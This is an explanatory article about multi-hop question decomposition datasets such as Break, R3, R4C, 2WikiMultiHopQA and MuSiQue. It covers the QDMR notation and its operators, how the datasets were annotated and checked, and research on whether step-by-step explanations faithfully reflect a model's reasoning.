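# Question decomposition datasets (Break, R3) and faithful explanations in multi-hop question answering

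## What makes a decomposition a faithful explanation?

Multi-hop questions are questions whose answers require combining two or more facts or operations. A question decomposition dataset pairs these questions with decompositions, ordered lists of simpler steps that together answer the question. The two main datasets are Break and R3. *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) presented Break, which covers 83,978 questions from ten older datasets. *R3* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) annotated more than 60,000 questions from one older dataset.

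*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) collected about 113,000 questions by showing crowd workers paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles and asking for questions that need facts from both. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the source of R3's questions, collected about 96,000 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a single passage.

A list of steps looks like an explanation of the answer, and that is much of its appeal. But it may describe how a person would get to the answer while the system got there some other way. One HotpotQA question shows the problem well. It asks for the year in which Guns N' Roses performed a promo for the film where Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split it into two sub-questions:

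1. Which film stars Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective? (*End of Days*)
2. In what year did Guns N' Roses perform a promo for *End of Days*? (1999)

*End of Days* is the bridge entity here, the intermediate answer that links the first fact to the second. The system receives ten paragraphs. One describes the film, and another describes the song "Oh My God", which came out in 1999 on the film's soundtrack. The other eight are distractors, including one on *True Lies*, a 1994 Schwarzenegger film. A model of the time correctly answered the full question with 1999, but when Tang and colleagues gave it only the first sub-question, it answered *True Lies*.

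Tang and colleagues suggest that the model may have found the right year, despite naming the wrong film, by matching the band's name in the question to the band's name in the paragraph and taking the year beside it. That would be a reasoning shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without the steps the question appears to require. *End of Days* itself came out in 1999, so the right year appears in both useful paragraphs, which would make the shortcut easier. The evidence is indirect, since the model named *True Lies* in a separate run and nobody observed which film, if any, it relied on when it answered the whole question. Still, if it had printed the two steps above next to its answer, most readers would have accepted them.

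### Valid, plausible, faithful

A decomposition is *valid* if its steps, correctly carried out, give the correct answer. The two steps about *End of Days* are valid. Validity depends only on the question and the documents, so one can check it without running a model. The quality figures for both datasets measure the validity of the annotators' work. Wolfson and colleagues found 97.4% of the annotated Break decompositions they checked to be correct, and Wang and colleagues report a validation accuracy of 95.92% for R3.

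The definition is loose. A decomposition that finds the film and then asks when it came out would also yield 1999, though it answers a different question. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similarly loose test, which counts a decomposition as valid when it leads to the recorded answer. *Hi-Q* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a language model checks whether two partial questions, when recombined, are equivalent to the original and keep all its constraints. The looser test is easier to run on Break because, as *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out, the dataset has gold labels only for final answers, not intermediate ones.

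An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning by which the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of this distinction. It describes a system with a separate component that learned to write explanations from human-written examples. These explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about high-stakes uses, such as a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

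For the Guns N' Roses question, the faithful explanation may well be that the model picked a year because it appeared next to the band's name, which no annotator would write as a decomposition. Unfaithful explanations can also make a model look less capable than it is. *NeuroFaith* (2025) includes a two-step question where the model's explanation gave the wrong bridge entity, Sam Cooke, although the right one, Louis Armstrong, was recoverable from its internal states.

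### Testing for faithfulness, and settling for degrees of it

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their definition of faithfulness that neither human judgment nor gold labels should be used to evaluate it. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, and if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Gold labels record what a model *should* do, but a good method has to explain wrong answers as well as right ones. The same problem applies to Break and R3, where a system could print the gold decomposition for every question, answer each question by a shortcut, and get full marks for its steps.

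Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be checked like any other. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a network draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decides.

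So what would count as a test? Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition in the literature, only three assumptions that existing tests lean on, and they do not vouch for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

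The first assumption seems doubtful for any single question, because a system that finds the film first and a system that matches words will both answer 1999. Only a wider set of questions, including some where word matching fails, can distinguish them.

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that methods are unfaithful, treating one counterexample as enough. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because every method will fail, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". An explanation only approximates what the model does and loses information, so for some inputs it will deviate from the real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg instead want measures of whether a method is faithful *enough* to be useful, and they suggest assessing this either for particular models and tasks or for particular inputs, down to a single decision.

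The argument fits some explanations better than others. A two-step decomposition omits nearly everything a neural network computes, but what it includes can still be accurate. The claim that the year a model gave depended on the film it selected can be clearly true for one answer and false for the next. How often such claims hold across answers is a matter of degree.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a test of that dependence for a chain in which a prompt *e*₁ leads to an intermediate step *e*₂ and then to a solution *e*₃. The weaker of its two definitions requires only that the model write the correct *e*₂ and *e*₃ for every prompt, which a model can do even if it produces its answer first and generates a matching step afterwards. Under the stronger definition, the test is to replace *e*₂ with something that does not follow from *e*₁ and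 see whether *e*₃ follows the altered step or still follows the prompt. In the running example, one would swap *End of Days* for a film with a promo from another year. If the model still answers 1999, its answer does not depend on the film.

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is still the usual one, and Sun (2026) adopts it in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. In Sun's experiments on chain of thought, the free-form reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, training a model to do better on one proxy did not consistently improve its results on others. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) assigns a graded unfaithfulness score to single steps and to whole answers. One component measures how far an answer depends on steps that should not affect it,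 and this component rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88. Such a score measures faithfulness only as its own test defines it.

### Grounded is something else

Recent work on multi-hop questions often uses "faithful" for a different property. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning step faithful when the knowledge it uses lies within the minimal set of evidence needed for the question. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the written reasoning and checks, among other things, whether the cited documents support its claims and whether the answer follows from it. *Grounded* is the clearer word for a step that the supplied documents support. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two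 senses of faithfulness, agreement with the input in traditional text generation and an accurate account of the model's reasoning in work on explanations.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. In its example, a language model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but the model very likely learned the answer in training and may have looked for a document that agreed with it, which the paper calls post-rationalization. A model that took the answer from the document would have produced the same text. The paper therefore sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the document is among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. Checks for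 grounding test the second condition but not the third. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. That figure comes from 2024 models and is out of date, but with any model, a document can support a statement without having had a causal effect on it.

When Liu and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters, its "Faithfulness" score on MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, rose from 58% to 84%. The written reasoning became more consistent and better supported, which is useful for auditing. But the judge never altered a step to see whether the answer changed, so the score doesn't measure whether the model's answers depended on that reasoning.

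A step can also be faithful without being grounded. If the model in the running example had actually used *True Lies* as its intermediate answer, a step naming *True Lies* would be faithful, but also ungrounded and wrong. Anyone debugging the system would want to see that step.

### Supporting facts or a program

*A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) treats an explanation as an account of how the model got from the problem to its conclusion, and distinguishes two forms. A *knowledge-based* explanation presents the relevant facts or inference rules. HotpotQA supports this form because its crowd workers marked the sentences that determine each answer. An *operational* explanation is a program, a composition of basic operations whose execution gives the answer. For the Guns N' Roses question, a knowledge-based explanation would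 be a sentence about the film and a sentence about the song. An operational explanation would be an instruction to find the film and then find the year of the promo for the film returned by the first step.

The difference matters more when a question requires arithmetic. In one of R3's examples, a football report mentions field goals of 48, 29 and 41 yards, and the question asks how many were over 40. Three supporting sentences don't show whether the system discarded the 29 and counted the rest or guessed 2. A program specifies that the system selects the field goals over 40 yards and then counts them.

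Thayaparan and colleagues classified 17 datasets that support explanations and found that only Break and R3 had operational explanations. They attributed the shortage of operational systems to the lack of large datasets before 2020. Most systems that combined neural networks with programs had learned from questions and final answers alone, with no direct signal about which operations to use. Researchers had already found faithfulness problems in some compositional networks, which assemble a network for each question from modules meant to perform one operation each. Some of these modules did not perform their intended operation.

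Thayaparan and colleagues make this proposal in their survey's closing list of open research questions. They hoped that Break and R3 would let researchers train systems directly on the steps, and that this would improve both accuracy and faithfulness in compositional networks and in generating symbolic programs.

It is easy to see why training on gold decompositions might improve accuracy. The hope that it will also make explanations faithful is harder to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg, who had argued a few months earlier that nobody can provide supervision for faithfulness, because nobody knows the model's reasoning well enough to label it. Gold decompositions do not contain such labels, since people wrote them without reference to any model. Both positions can hold only if training on human steps changes the reasoning itself, so that the model comes to work in the way its explanation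 describes. Training might do that, or it might teach a model to write *End of Days* and still take the year next to the band's name.

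## How does Break turn a question into steps?

The gold decompositions in Break are numbered lists in something close to plain English. For "How many states border Colorado?" the list has three steps:

1. Colorado
2. border states of #1
3. number of #2

In the data, every step also begins with the word "return". The sign #1 stands for the first step's result, so the second step is to find the states that border Colorado. Wolfson and colleagues call this notation Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR). They modelled it on SQL, the standard language for querying databases, but kept the steps in ordinary words so that people who cannot program could write them.

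Break is also meant to use one notation for every kind of source. The Allen Institute for AI's announcement page, *Break*, argues that questions about a paragraph, an image or a database often need the same operations, such as chaining facts and counting, but that models had to learn these from scratch for each task. With a shared notation, one question could draw on two sources. For example, to name the political parties of the most densely populated country, a system could get the country from a database and the parties from a text.

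### References and the step graph

The QDMR of a question *x* is a sequence of steps ⟨*s*¹, …, *s*ⁿ⟩. Each step applies one operator, which is the type of action it performs, and contains only words from a list specific to *x* and references to earlier steps. The result of the last step, *s*ⁿ, is the answer to *x*.

The references turn the list into a step graph. Each step is a node, and an arrow runs from step *j* to step *i* whenever step *i* contains #*j*. Because a step can only refer to earlier steps, the arrows never form a loop.

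The graph for Colorado is a simple chain, but a comparison produces a fork. One HotpotQA question asks whether *Charley and the Angel* or *The Boatniks* came out first. Its decomposition looks up one release date, then the other, and returns the lower of #1 and #2. Arrows run from both dates to the last step, but none runs between the dates, so an annotator could have written the two lookups in either order. *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs* (Hasson and Berant, 2021) uses this fact to put differently ordered lists into one standard order, placing each step one layer after the latest step it refers to.

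### The 13 operators

To define the operators, Wolfson and colleagues assume an "idealized" knowledge base that contains every entity and relation the question mentions. They also assume functions that map phrases to it, so that "Colorado" refers to the state and "border states of" refers to a relation between states. Assuming this hypothetical knowledge base lets them use the same definitions for a photograph and a table of flights, but anyone who wants to carry out the steps needs a real source instead.

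Select, filter and project find things:

- *Select* takes a phrase *w* and returns the entities it names: select(*w*) = ground(*w*).
- *Filter* keeps the members of a set *S* that meet a condition: filter(*S*, *w*) = *S* ∩ {*o* : *r*(*e*, *o*) is true}. The phrase *w* supplies both the relation *r* and the entity *e*. In "#1 from Toronto", *S* is a set of flights, *r* is the relation between a city and the flights that leave it, and *e* is Toronto.
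- *Project* moves from one set to a related one: project(*w*, *S*) = {*o* : *r*(*e*, *o*) is true for some *e* in *S*}. "The head coach of #1" moves from a team to a person.

The *aggregate* operator computes one number from a whole set, such as a count, a sum or an average. The *group* operator computes one such number for each member of a second set, as in "the number of #2 for each #1". If *V*(*e*) is the set of objects in *S*ₒ that belong to the entity *e*, then group(agg, *S*ₒ, *S*ₑ) = {agg(*V*(*e*)) : *e* ∈ *S*ₑ}.

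*Comparative*, *superlative* and *sort* use such numbers to choose or order entities. Comparative keeps the entities whose number *n* satisfies a comparison with a fixed number *n*′: comparative(*S*ₑ, *S*ₙ, com, *n*′) = {*e* : *e* has the number *n*, and com(*n*, *n*′) is true}, where com is <, ≤, >, ≥, = or ≠. Superlative keeps the entities with the highest or lowest number, and sort orders all the entities by their numbers.

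*Union*, *discard* and *intersection* combine sets. Union is the ordinary set operation, which annotators write with a comma ("#1, #2"), and discard removes one set from another ("#1 besides #2"). Intersection is defined as finding the entities that belong to both sets, then returning whatever relates to them. The accompanying example is a request for the parties with representatives in both New York and Pennsylvania, which clearly means parties that have someone in each set. Taken literally, the definition would return no parties, because no representative sits for both states.

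The *Boolean* and *arithmetic* operators work on single values. Boolean checks whether a relation holds, as in "if #3 is the same as #4", and arithmetic adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers.

The released files use a fourteenth tag, "comparison", which is listed in the dataset's repository, *Break* (2020). It covers steps like the last one in the film example, which picks the lower of two values.

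### One question, from text to result

One of the paper's examples is "Who are the authors who have more than 500 papers?" The steps are easier to follow with a threshold of two. Suppose a database contains three authors. Ames wrote papers P1 and P2, Ames and Brandt wrote P3 together, Brandt wrote P4, and Castillo wrote P5.

| Step | Pseudo-logical form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. authors | SELECT[authors] | Ames, Brandt, Castillo |
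| 2. papers of #1 | PROJECT[papers of, #1] | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 |
| 3. number of #2 for each #1 | GROUP[count, #2, #1] | Ames 3, Brandt 2, Castillo 1 |
| 4. #1 where #3 is more than 2 | COMPARATIVE[#1, #3, >, 2] | Ames |

The middle column shows a slightly simplified version of the *pseudo-logical form* that accompanies most QDMRs. Its operators and references are formal, but "authors" and "papers of" are still English phrases, so a computer can't run the form until someone links those phrases to columns in a database.

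Step 2 returns five papers, but the counts in step 3 add up to six because P3 has two authors. The group operator therefore cannot work from step 2's result alone, which is a plain set that does not record who wrote each paper. Wolfson and colleagues handle this with a mapping function that follows the references back to earlier steps. It starts from one author, applies "papers of" to that author only, and passes the result on to be counted. Step 4 uses the same function to match each count to its author.

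A QDMR contains no results, so a system that printed only the final column would give a fuller explanation than the QDMR.

### Coarser steps for questions about text

For some questions about text, Break provides a coarser version called high-level QDMR. One question asks when an animated character first appeared, and identifies the character through the actress who provides its voice. The high-level steps are:

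1. the actress that played Pearl Gallagher on the TV sitcom *Different Strokes*
2. the animated character that #1 is the voice of
3. the year that #2 debuted in

The first step combines a select with two filters. Standard QDMR would start with all actresses, keep those who played Pearl Gallagher, and then keep those who did so on *Different Strokes*. These steps suit a database, which can list actresses and narrow the list. But a reading-comprehension model takes a question and a passage and usually returns a phrase from the passage, so it can't give a sensible answer to "actresses".

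Wolfson and colleagues noticed that crowd workers who write questions from a passage tend to produce long phrases that match long phrases in the passage. Splitting such a phrase and having a model process each piece separately gives it more chances to go wrong. High-level QDMR therefore merges three combinations of operators:

- Select and project merge when the select step only names an entity. "The birthdate of Jane" replaces "Jane" followed by "birthdate of #1".
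- Select and filter merge, as in the step about the actress.
- Filter, group and comparative merge when a condition contains a hidden count. One example starts with the yard lines from which teams scored in the fourth quarter and keeps those "that both teams scored from". Spelled out, this means grouping the teams by yard line and keeping the lines with exactly two teams.

The yard-line step contains most of the reasoning in its question, but a high-level decomposition does not show how to carry out that step. A model's report that it followed such a step could be accurate and still not show how the model determined which lines qualified.

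High-level decompositions are much shorter, and complicated operators are rarer in them:

| | Standard QDMR | High-level QDMR |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decompositions | 60,150 | 23,828 |
| One or two steps | 10.7% | 59.8% |
| Five or more steps | 44.5% | 8.7% |
| Contain project | 69.0% | 35.6% |
| Contain filter | 53.2% | 15.3% |
| Contain comparative | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain group | 9.7% | 0.7% |
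| Contain superlative | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Contain arithmetic | 5.4% | 11.2% |

Some of the difference is only in notation, since the figures count a merged step as a single select or filter. The questions also differ, as only the standard set includes questions about databases and images. Superlatives and arithmetic are more common in the high-level set, probably because DROP, which has many numerical questions, supplies 43% of it but only 17% of the standard set.

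Break has only high-level decompositions for its HotpotQA questions, the kind of question that most research on multi-hop reading uses. These decompositions are usually chains of two or three long steps.

### Who wrote the steps, and for which questions

Wolfson and colleagues sampled the questions in Break from ten existing datasets. People wrote all of these questions, except in ComplexWebQuestions, where annotators paraphrased questions generated by a program.

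| Source dataset | What the questions are about | Standard | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | a database of research papers | 195 | 0 |
| ATIS | a flight database | 4,906 | 0 |
| GeoQuery | a database of US geography | 877 | 0 |
| Spider | many different databases | 7,982 | 0 |
| CLEVR-Humans | images of simple objects | 13,935 | 0 |
| NLVR2 | photographs | 13,517 | 0 |
| ComQA | text | 5,520 | 0 |
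| ComplexWebQuestions | text | 2,988 | 2,991 |
| DROP | text | 10,230 | 10,262 |
| HotpotQA (hard questions) | text | 0 | 10,575 |

About half of Break's 83,978 items concern text, a third concern images and a sixth concern databases. Each item is a decomposition, and many questions from DROP and ComplexWebQuestions have two, one of each kind. Break has roughly 71,000 distinct questions if the two sets of decompositions cover almost the same questions, as their sizes suggest.

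The annotators were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To qualify, they had to study the instructions and decompose ten questions that together required every operator. The 64 people who got at least eight right wrote the whole dataset, averaging about 1,300 decompositions each. They earned $0.40 per question, or about $12 an hour. During collection, experts reviewed more than 9,000 annotations and kept only workers who were consistently at least 90% correct.

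The interface showed workers only the question and restricted their vocabulary to the question's words and their inflections, references such as #2, and 66 function words and phrases such as "if" and "for each". Hasson and Berant also describe permitted words that fit the subject matter even if they aren't in the question. For example, annotators could write "flights" for any ATIS question because ATIS is about booking flights. For a DROP question about which of two census groups is smaller, the annotator had to supply the word "size" to write a decomposition that finds the size of each group.

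These limits kept the wording uniform enough for a program to process. The operator tags in Break come from a rule-based algorithm by Wolfson and colleagues, not from the annotators. The algorithm infers each operator from the phrasing, so "besides" signals a discard and "for each" signals a group.

### How good are the decompositions?

Wolfson and colleagues report that the experts who wrote the annotation guidelines checked a random sample of 500 decompositions and judged 97.4% correct. This includes 93.8% that were fully broken down and 3.6% with a step that annotators could have split further.

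Superlatives caused some of the incomplete cases. For "What color is the biggest sphere in the picture?", one annotator went from spheres to "#1 that is the biggest" without a step for finding the size of each sphere.

One Break annotation contains an outright error, though a casual reader could easily accept its steps as an explanation. The question asks for the names and locations of private institutions founded after 1990. The annotator found the institutions founded after 1990, separately found the private ones, and joined the two sets with a comma. In QDMR a comma means union, so the result includes public institutions founded in 2001 and private ones founded in 1850.

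Another error is in an example from *BREAK*, the dataset's card on the hosting site Hugging Face. The question is which flights are available tomorrow from Denver to Philadelphia. The steps select flights and filter them by each city and then by availability, but leave out "tomorrow", so even if carried out correctly, they could return a flight that leaves next week.

A second check tested whether the wording was regular enough to convert into pseudo-logical forms. The algorithm found an operator for every step in 99.5% of the standard QDMRs. In a sample of 350, it chose the right operator at every step 99.4% of the time, and 93.1% of the logical forms were fully accurate. The remaining errors came from decompositions that were wrong or incomplete. Both this check and the one on 500 items assumed that the words in each step correspond to something in the idealized knowledge base, and neither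 involved running the steps on real data.

Two later projects executed Break's logical forms for the database questions. Saparina and Osokin (2021), in *SPARQLing Database Queries from Intermediate Question Decompositions*, note that the logical forms come with no formal specification of how to execute them, so their translator had to supply one. They also had to connect each phrase to a table, column or value. They accepted a decomposition only if its query returned the same result as the query experts had written for Spider. Decompositions for 4,350 of the 6,921 Spider questions in their training data, or 63%, passed this check.

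Wolfson, Deutch and Berant (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Text-to-SQL Parsing through Question Decomposition*, did better with a more flexible search. They wrote a rule for converting each operator into SQL. For example, a filter step adds a condition to the query, and a project step joins the tables that contain the two related things. The method produced a query that returned the correct answer for 77.8% of 9,313 questions with human-written decompositions, nearly all from Break. They read 100 of the successful queries and judged that 95 matched the question's meaning, rather than returning the right answer by accident.

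The 77.8% is only an indirect measure of how many decompositions are valid. It may be too high because the search had access to the correct answer and could alter a query until it matched, for example by replacing a count with a sum or turning a filter into a superlative. However, many failures had little to do with the annotators, which lowers the figure. In a sample of 100 failures, about 23% involved conditions that could be found only in the database. For example, GeoQuery defines a "major river" as one with a length above 750, which nobody could guess from the question.

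The largest group, 42% of the sampled failures, had steps whose wording fitted none of the standard templates. That would be about 9% of all the questions tested, far more than the 0.5% of items that the original algorithm could not convert. Both figures can be right only if the later project applied the templates more strictly or if database questions contain much more irregular wording. A decomposition with unusual wording can still be valid, but its steps are less useful as a program.

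### What the annotators never saw

The question about Guns N' Roses and the Schwarzenegger film could have these high-level steps in Break:

1. the film where Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective
2. the year that Guns N' Roses performed a promo for #1

The title *End of Days* doesn't appear in the decomposition. An annotator who saw only the question would have had to recall the film, and the restricted vocabulary would have ruled out its title anyway. Tang and colleagues' test relied on that intermediate answer, but a Break decomposition has only the reference #1 in its place. If a model returned *True Lies* for the first step, nothing in Break would show that the answer was wrong.

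The files do not include the final answer either. Each record has an identifier, the question, its decomposition, the operator tags and the part of the dataset it belongs to, and some have a logical form. To find the passage and the answer, a researcher has to look up the question by its identifier in its original dataset, but neither Break nor the original dataset includes the intermediate answers.

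Researchers who need answers to the intermediate steps have to generate them. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) edited decompositions to create new test questions, for example by changing "which was first of #1, #2" to "the difference of #1 and #2". When simple rules could not produce the new answer, they ran the steps one at a time. A separate reading-comprehension model answered the steps that required the passage, and a program did the comparisons and calculations. They discarded an item if, for example, the model returned a name where the next step required a number. The remaining intermediate answers are still one model's predictions, so they cannot serve as gold labels for judging another model.

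A question can have several correct decompositions. For "How many objects other than cylinders are there?", the gold steps remove the cylinders and count what is left. Subtracting the number of cylinders from the total number of objects gives the same answer. Both decompositions are valid, but only the second is a faithful explanation of a system that subtracts.

Sometimes the source makes the gold steps unnecessary. Saparina and Osokin discuss the question "For each state, how many teachers are there?" Its decomposition finds the teachers in each state and counts them. If the database already has a column with the number of teachers, the right procedure is to read that column. Similarly with text, Break decomposes "How many touchdowns were scored overall?" into finding the touchdowns and counting them, but if a match report gives the total, a person would copy it. A model that did the same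 would be reading the passage properly, and explaining its answer as the result of counting would be unfaithful.

*Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025), a paper on prompting language models, still uses Break's notation. It drops the words of each step and keeps the sequence of operators, such as select → project → group → superlative, which it calls the "problem-solving logic". In Break's own annotations, this sequence describes the question, not how any system answered it.

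## What do R3 and later datasets add to the steps?

R3 records the intermediate results that Break replaces with references such as #1. In the April 2020 R3 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that systems that output only answers are hard to explain and make people overestimate how well the systems understand text. They propose a task in which a system must output both its answer and its reasoning process, with the reasoning written in a notation called Text Reasoning Meaning Representation (TRMR).

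TRMR has three parts. For "How many field goals over 40 yards were made?", the question about the football report with field goals of 48, 29 and 41 yards, they work like this:

1. *Problem parsing* turns the question into a nested program. In simplified form, this is count(filter(field goals, over 40 yards)).
2. *Information retrieval* lists the values that the program needs from the passage: 48, 29 and 41.
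3. *Answer derivation* applies the program to those values. The filter keeps 48 and 41, and the count is 2.

The nesting replaces Break's references, since the inner operation runs first and the outer one uses its result. The operations come from a predefined set. This example needs ones that find, filter and count items, and other DROP questions need sorting and arithmetic.

The retrieved values reveal some errors that the program alone doesn't show. Suppose the report also mentions a missed attempt from 52 yards, and a system retrieves 48, 29 and 52. Its program is right and its answer is still 2, but its second value list doesn't match the gold one. If it retrieves only 48 and 29 and answers 1, the lists show that it failed to retrieve a field goal and then counted correctly.

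Thayaparan and colleagues classed R3's explanations as operational, which fits the first part of TRMR. The second part is closer to a knowledge-based explanation, so R3 has both kinds.

### Explaining an answer the annotator already knows

Break's annotators saw only the question, while R3's annotators also saw the passage and the answer. Software generated each R3 derivation, and people then edited it.

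| | Break | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from DROP | about 10,000 | more than 60,000 |
| Other sources | nine datasets | none |
| What annotators saw | question | passage, question and answer |
| Form of the steps | numbered list, close to English | nested program |
| Evidence from the passage | no | yes |
| Intermediate results | no | yes |
| Reported quality | 97.4% of a sample correct | 95.92% validation accuracy |

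Knowing the answer helps an annotator catch mistakes. The Break annotator who joined private institutions and institutions founded after 1990 with a comma would probably have noticed that the resulting list was far too long if they had known the answer. An annotator who sees the passage can also tell whether a match report gives the total number of touchdowns or the reader has to count them.

But an annotator who knows that the answer is 2 can stop at the first program that gives 2. Many DROP answers are small numbers, which are easy to reach by accident. If the recorded answer is wrong, the annotator has to reject the question or find steps that lead to the wrong answer. Annotators may also accept a bad derivation more easily when software has already filled it in. The 95.92% figure does not show how often they accepted bad derivations, since a program can reach the recorded answer and still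 misrepresent the question.

R3 has had little influence, probably because other researchers could not get the data. The paper has an anonymous placeholder where the download address should be, reports no model results, and describes itself as "work in progress". Its listing shows only one version, dated 2 April 2020, and there is no sign of a public release or a later experiment that used the data. Thayaparan and colleagues do not use it either. In practice, anyone who wanted to test their proposal on human-written operations had only Break.

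### Facts as triples

*R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) had already introduced a different way to record intermediate answers. It argues that HotpotQA's supporting sentences are too coarse to test reasoning. For example, one sentence states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by the band Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second fact matters for the question. A system that picks this sentence gets full credit whichever fact it used.

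R4C therefore breaks the evidence into triples of an entity, a relation and another entity. One HotpotQA question asks in which New York city the director of *Big Stone Gap* is based. The derivation has two triples:

1. *Big Stone Gap* – is directed by – Adriana Trigiani
2. Adriana Trigiani – is from – Greenwich Village, New York City

The bridge entity, Adriana Trigiani, appears in both triples, so one can check a system's intermediate answer directly. R4C has 4,588 questions, each with three derivations written by different workers. Unlike R3's annotators, these workers had to answer the question before explaining it. They chose from four candidate answers or "neither", and Inoue and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who chose wrongly. In a separate check, for 95.2% of cases, most judges said they could answer the question from the derivation alone.

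R4C's derivations don't include operations. For the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the derivation states that Derrickson is an American director and Wood was an American filmmaker, without a step that compares them. Readers can easily fill in that comparison, but for R3's question about field goals, omitting the operations would leave out most of the reasoning.

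Scoring is also difficult, because people word the same fact differently. Inoue and colleagues match each triple in a system's derivation *D* to at most one triple in a gold derivation *G*, and choose the matching with the highest total similarity, *c*. Precision is *c*/|*D*| and recall is *c*/|*G*|, where |*D*| and |*G*| are the numbers of triples. In their example, a system writes three triples, whose similarities to the matched gold triples are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, and the gold derivation has five triples. Precision is 1.9/3, or 0.63, and recall is 1.9/5, or 0.38. The score uses whichever of the three gold derivations fits best.

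Similarity here depends on how many characters one has to change to turn one phrase into the other, so a wrong answer can score well. If a system writes 1994 where the gold triple has 1999, three of the four characters match, and the wrong year scores 0.75. The measure is also too strict about wording. Derivations by qualified workers scored only 75.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall, because they were worded differently from the gold derivations. A simple rule that took the main verb of each supporting sentence and the first phrase after it scored 55.4%, nearly three-quarters of the workers' score. The rule had HotpotQA's gold sentences to work from, but it never used the question and had no reasoning to explain.

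*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) provides triples on a much larger scale. Its dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions, which a program generated from templates and Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The evidence consists of two triples, which give the 6th Earl as the father of the 7th and the 5th Earl as the father of the 6th. A system has to infer these two steps from the word "grandfather". The program used 28 rules about how relations combine, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather.

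A system's intermediate answer is again easy to compare with the gold one, and strict matching is possible here because both are database entries. But strict matching can reject a correct triple that uses a different name. Three graduate students who attempted 100 questions got 80.67% of the answers exactly right on average, but only 57.67% of the complete sets of triples. Ho and colleagues suspect that the score for triples was lower mainly because Wikidata often has several names for one person and the gold triple uses only one.

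Some gold triples also lack support in the text. The program checked that a name appeared in the relevant article, but not that the sentence expressed the relation. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the matching Wikipedia sentence describes her as the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues found mismatches in eight of 100 sampled items. A model that took its steps only from the text could lose marks on such items.

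The 2020 baseline model gave the exact answer to 36.53% of test questions and the exact triples for 1.07%. These scores are out of date, but the gap shows why the two should be scored separately. The joint score multiplies the precision for answers, supporting sentences and triples, and does the same for recall, so a right answer with no right triples gets zero. It does not test whether the answer depended on the triples. Many of the questions may not require the triples, since a model built for single-step questions solved 154,878 of them, or 80%. Ho and colleagues put all of those in the training set and used only harder questions in the development and test sets.

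### Building the question from its steps

A gold intermediate answer is less informative if a model can skip that step. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by building multi-hop questions from single-step ones. They took these from five existing datasets and looked for pairs in which the answer to the first question appears in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and another question asks who succeeded Sam Nujoma. People then combined such pairs into single questions, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

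In their example of what otherwise goes wrong, a HotpotQA question asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the novel without identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

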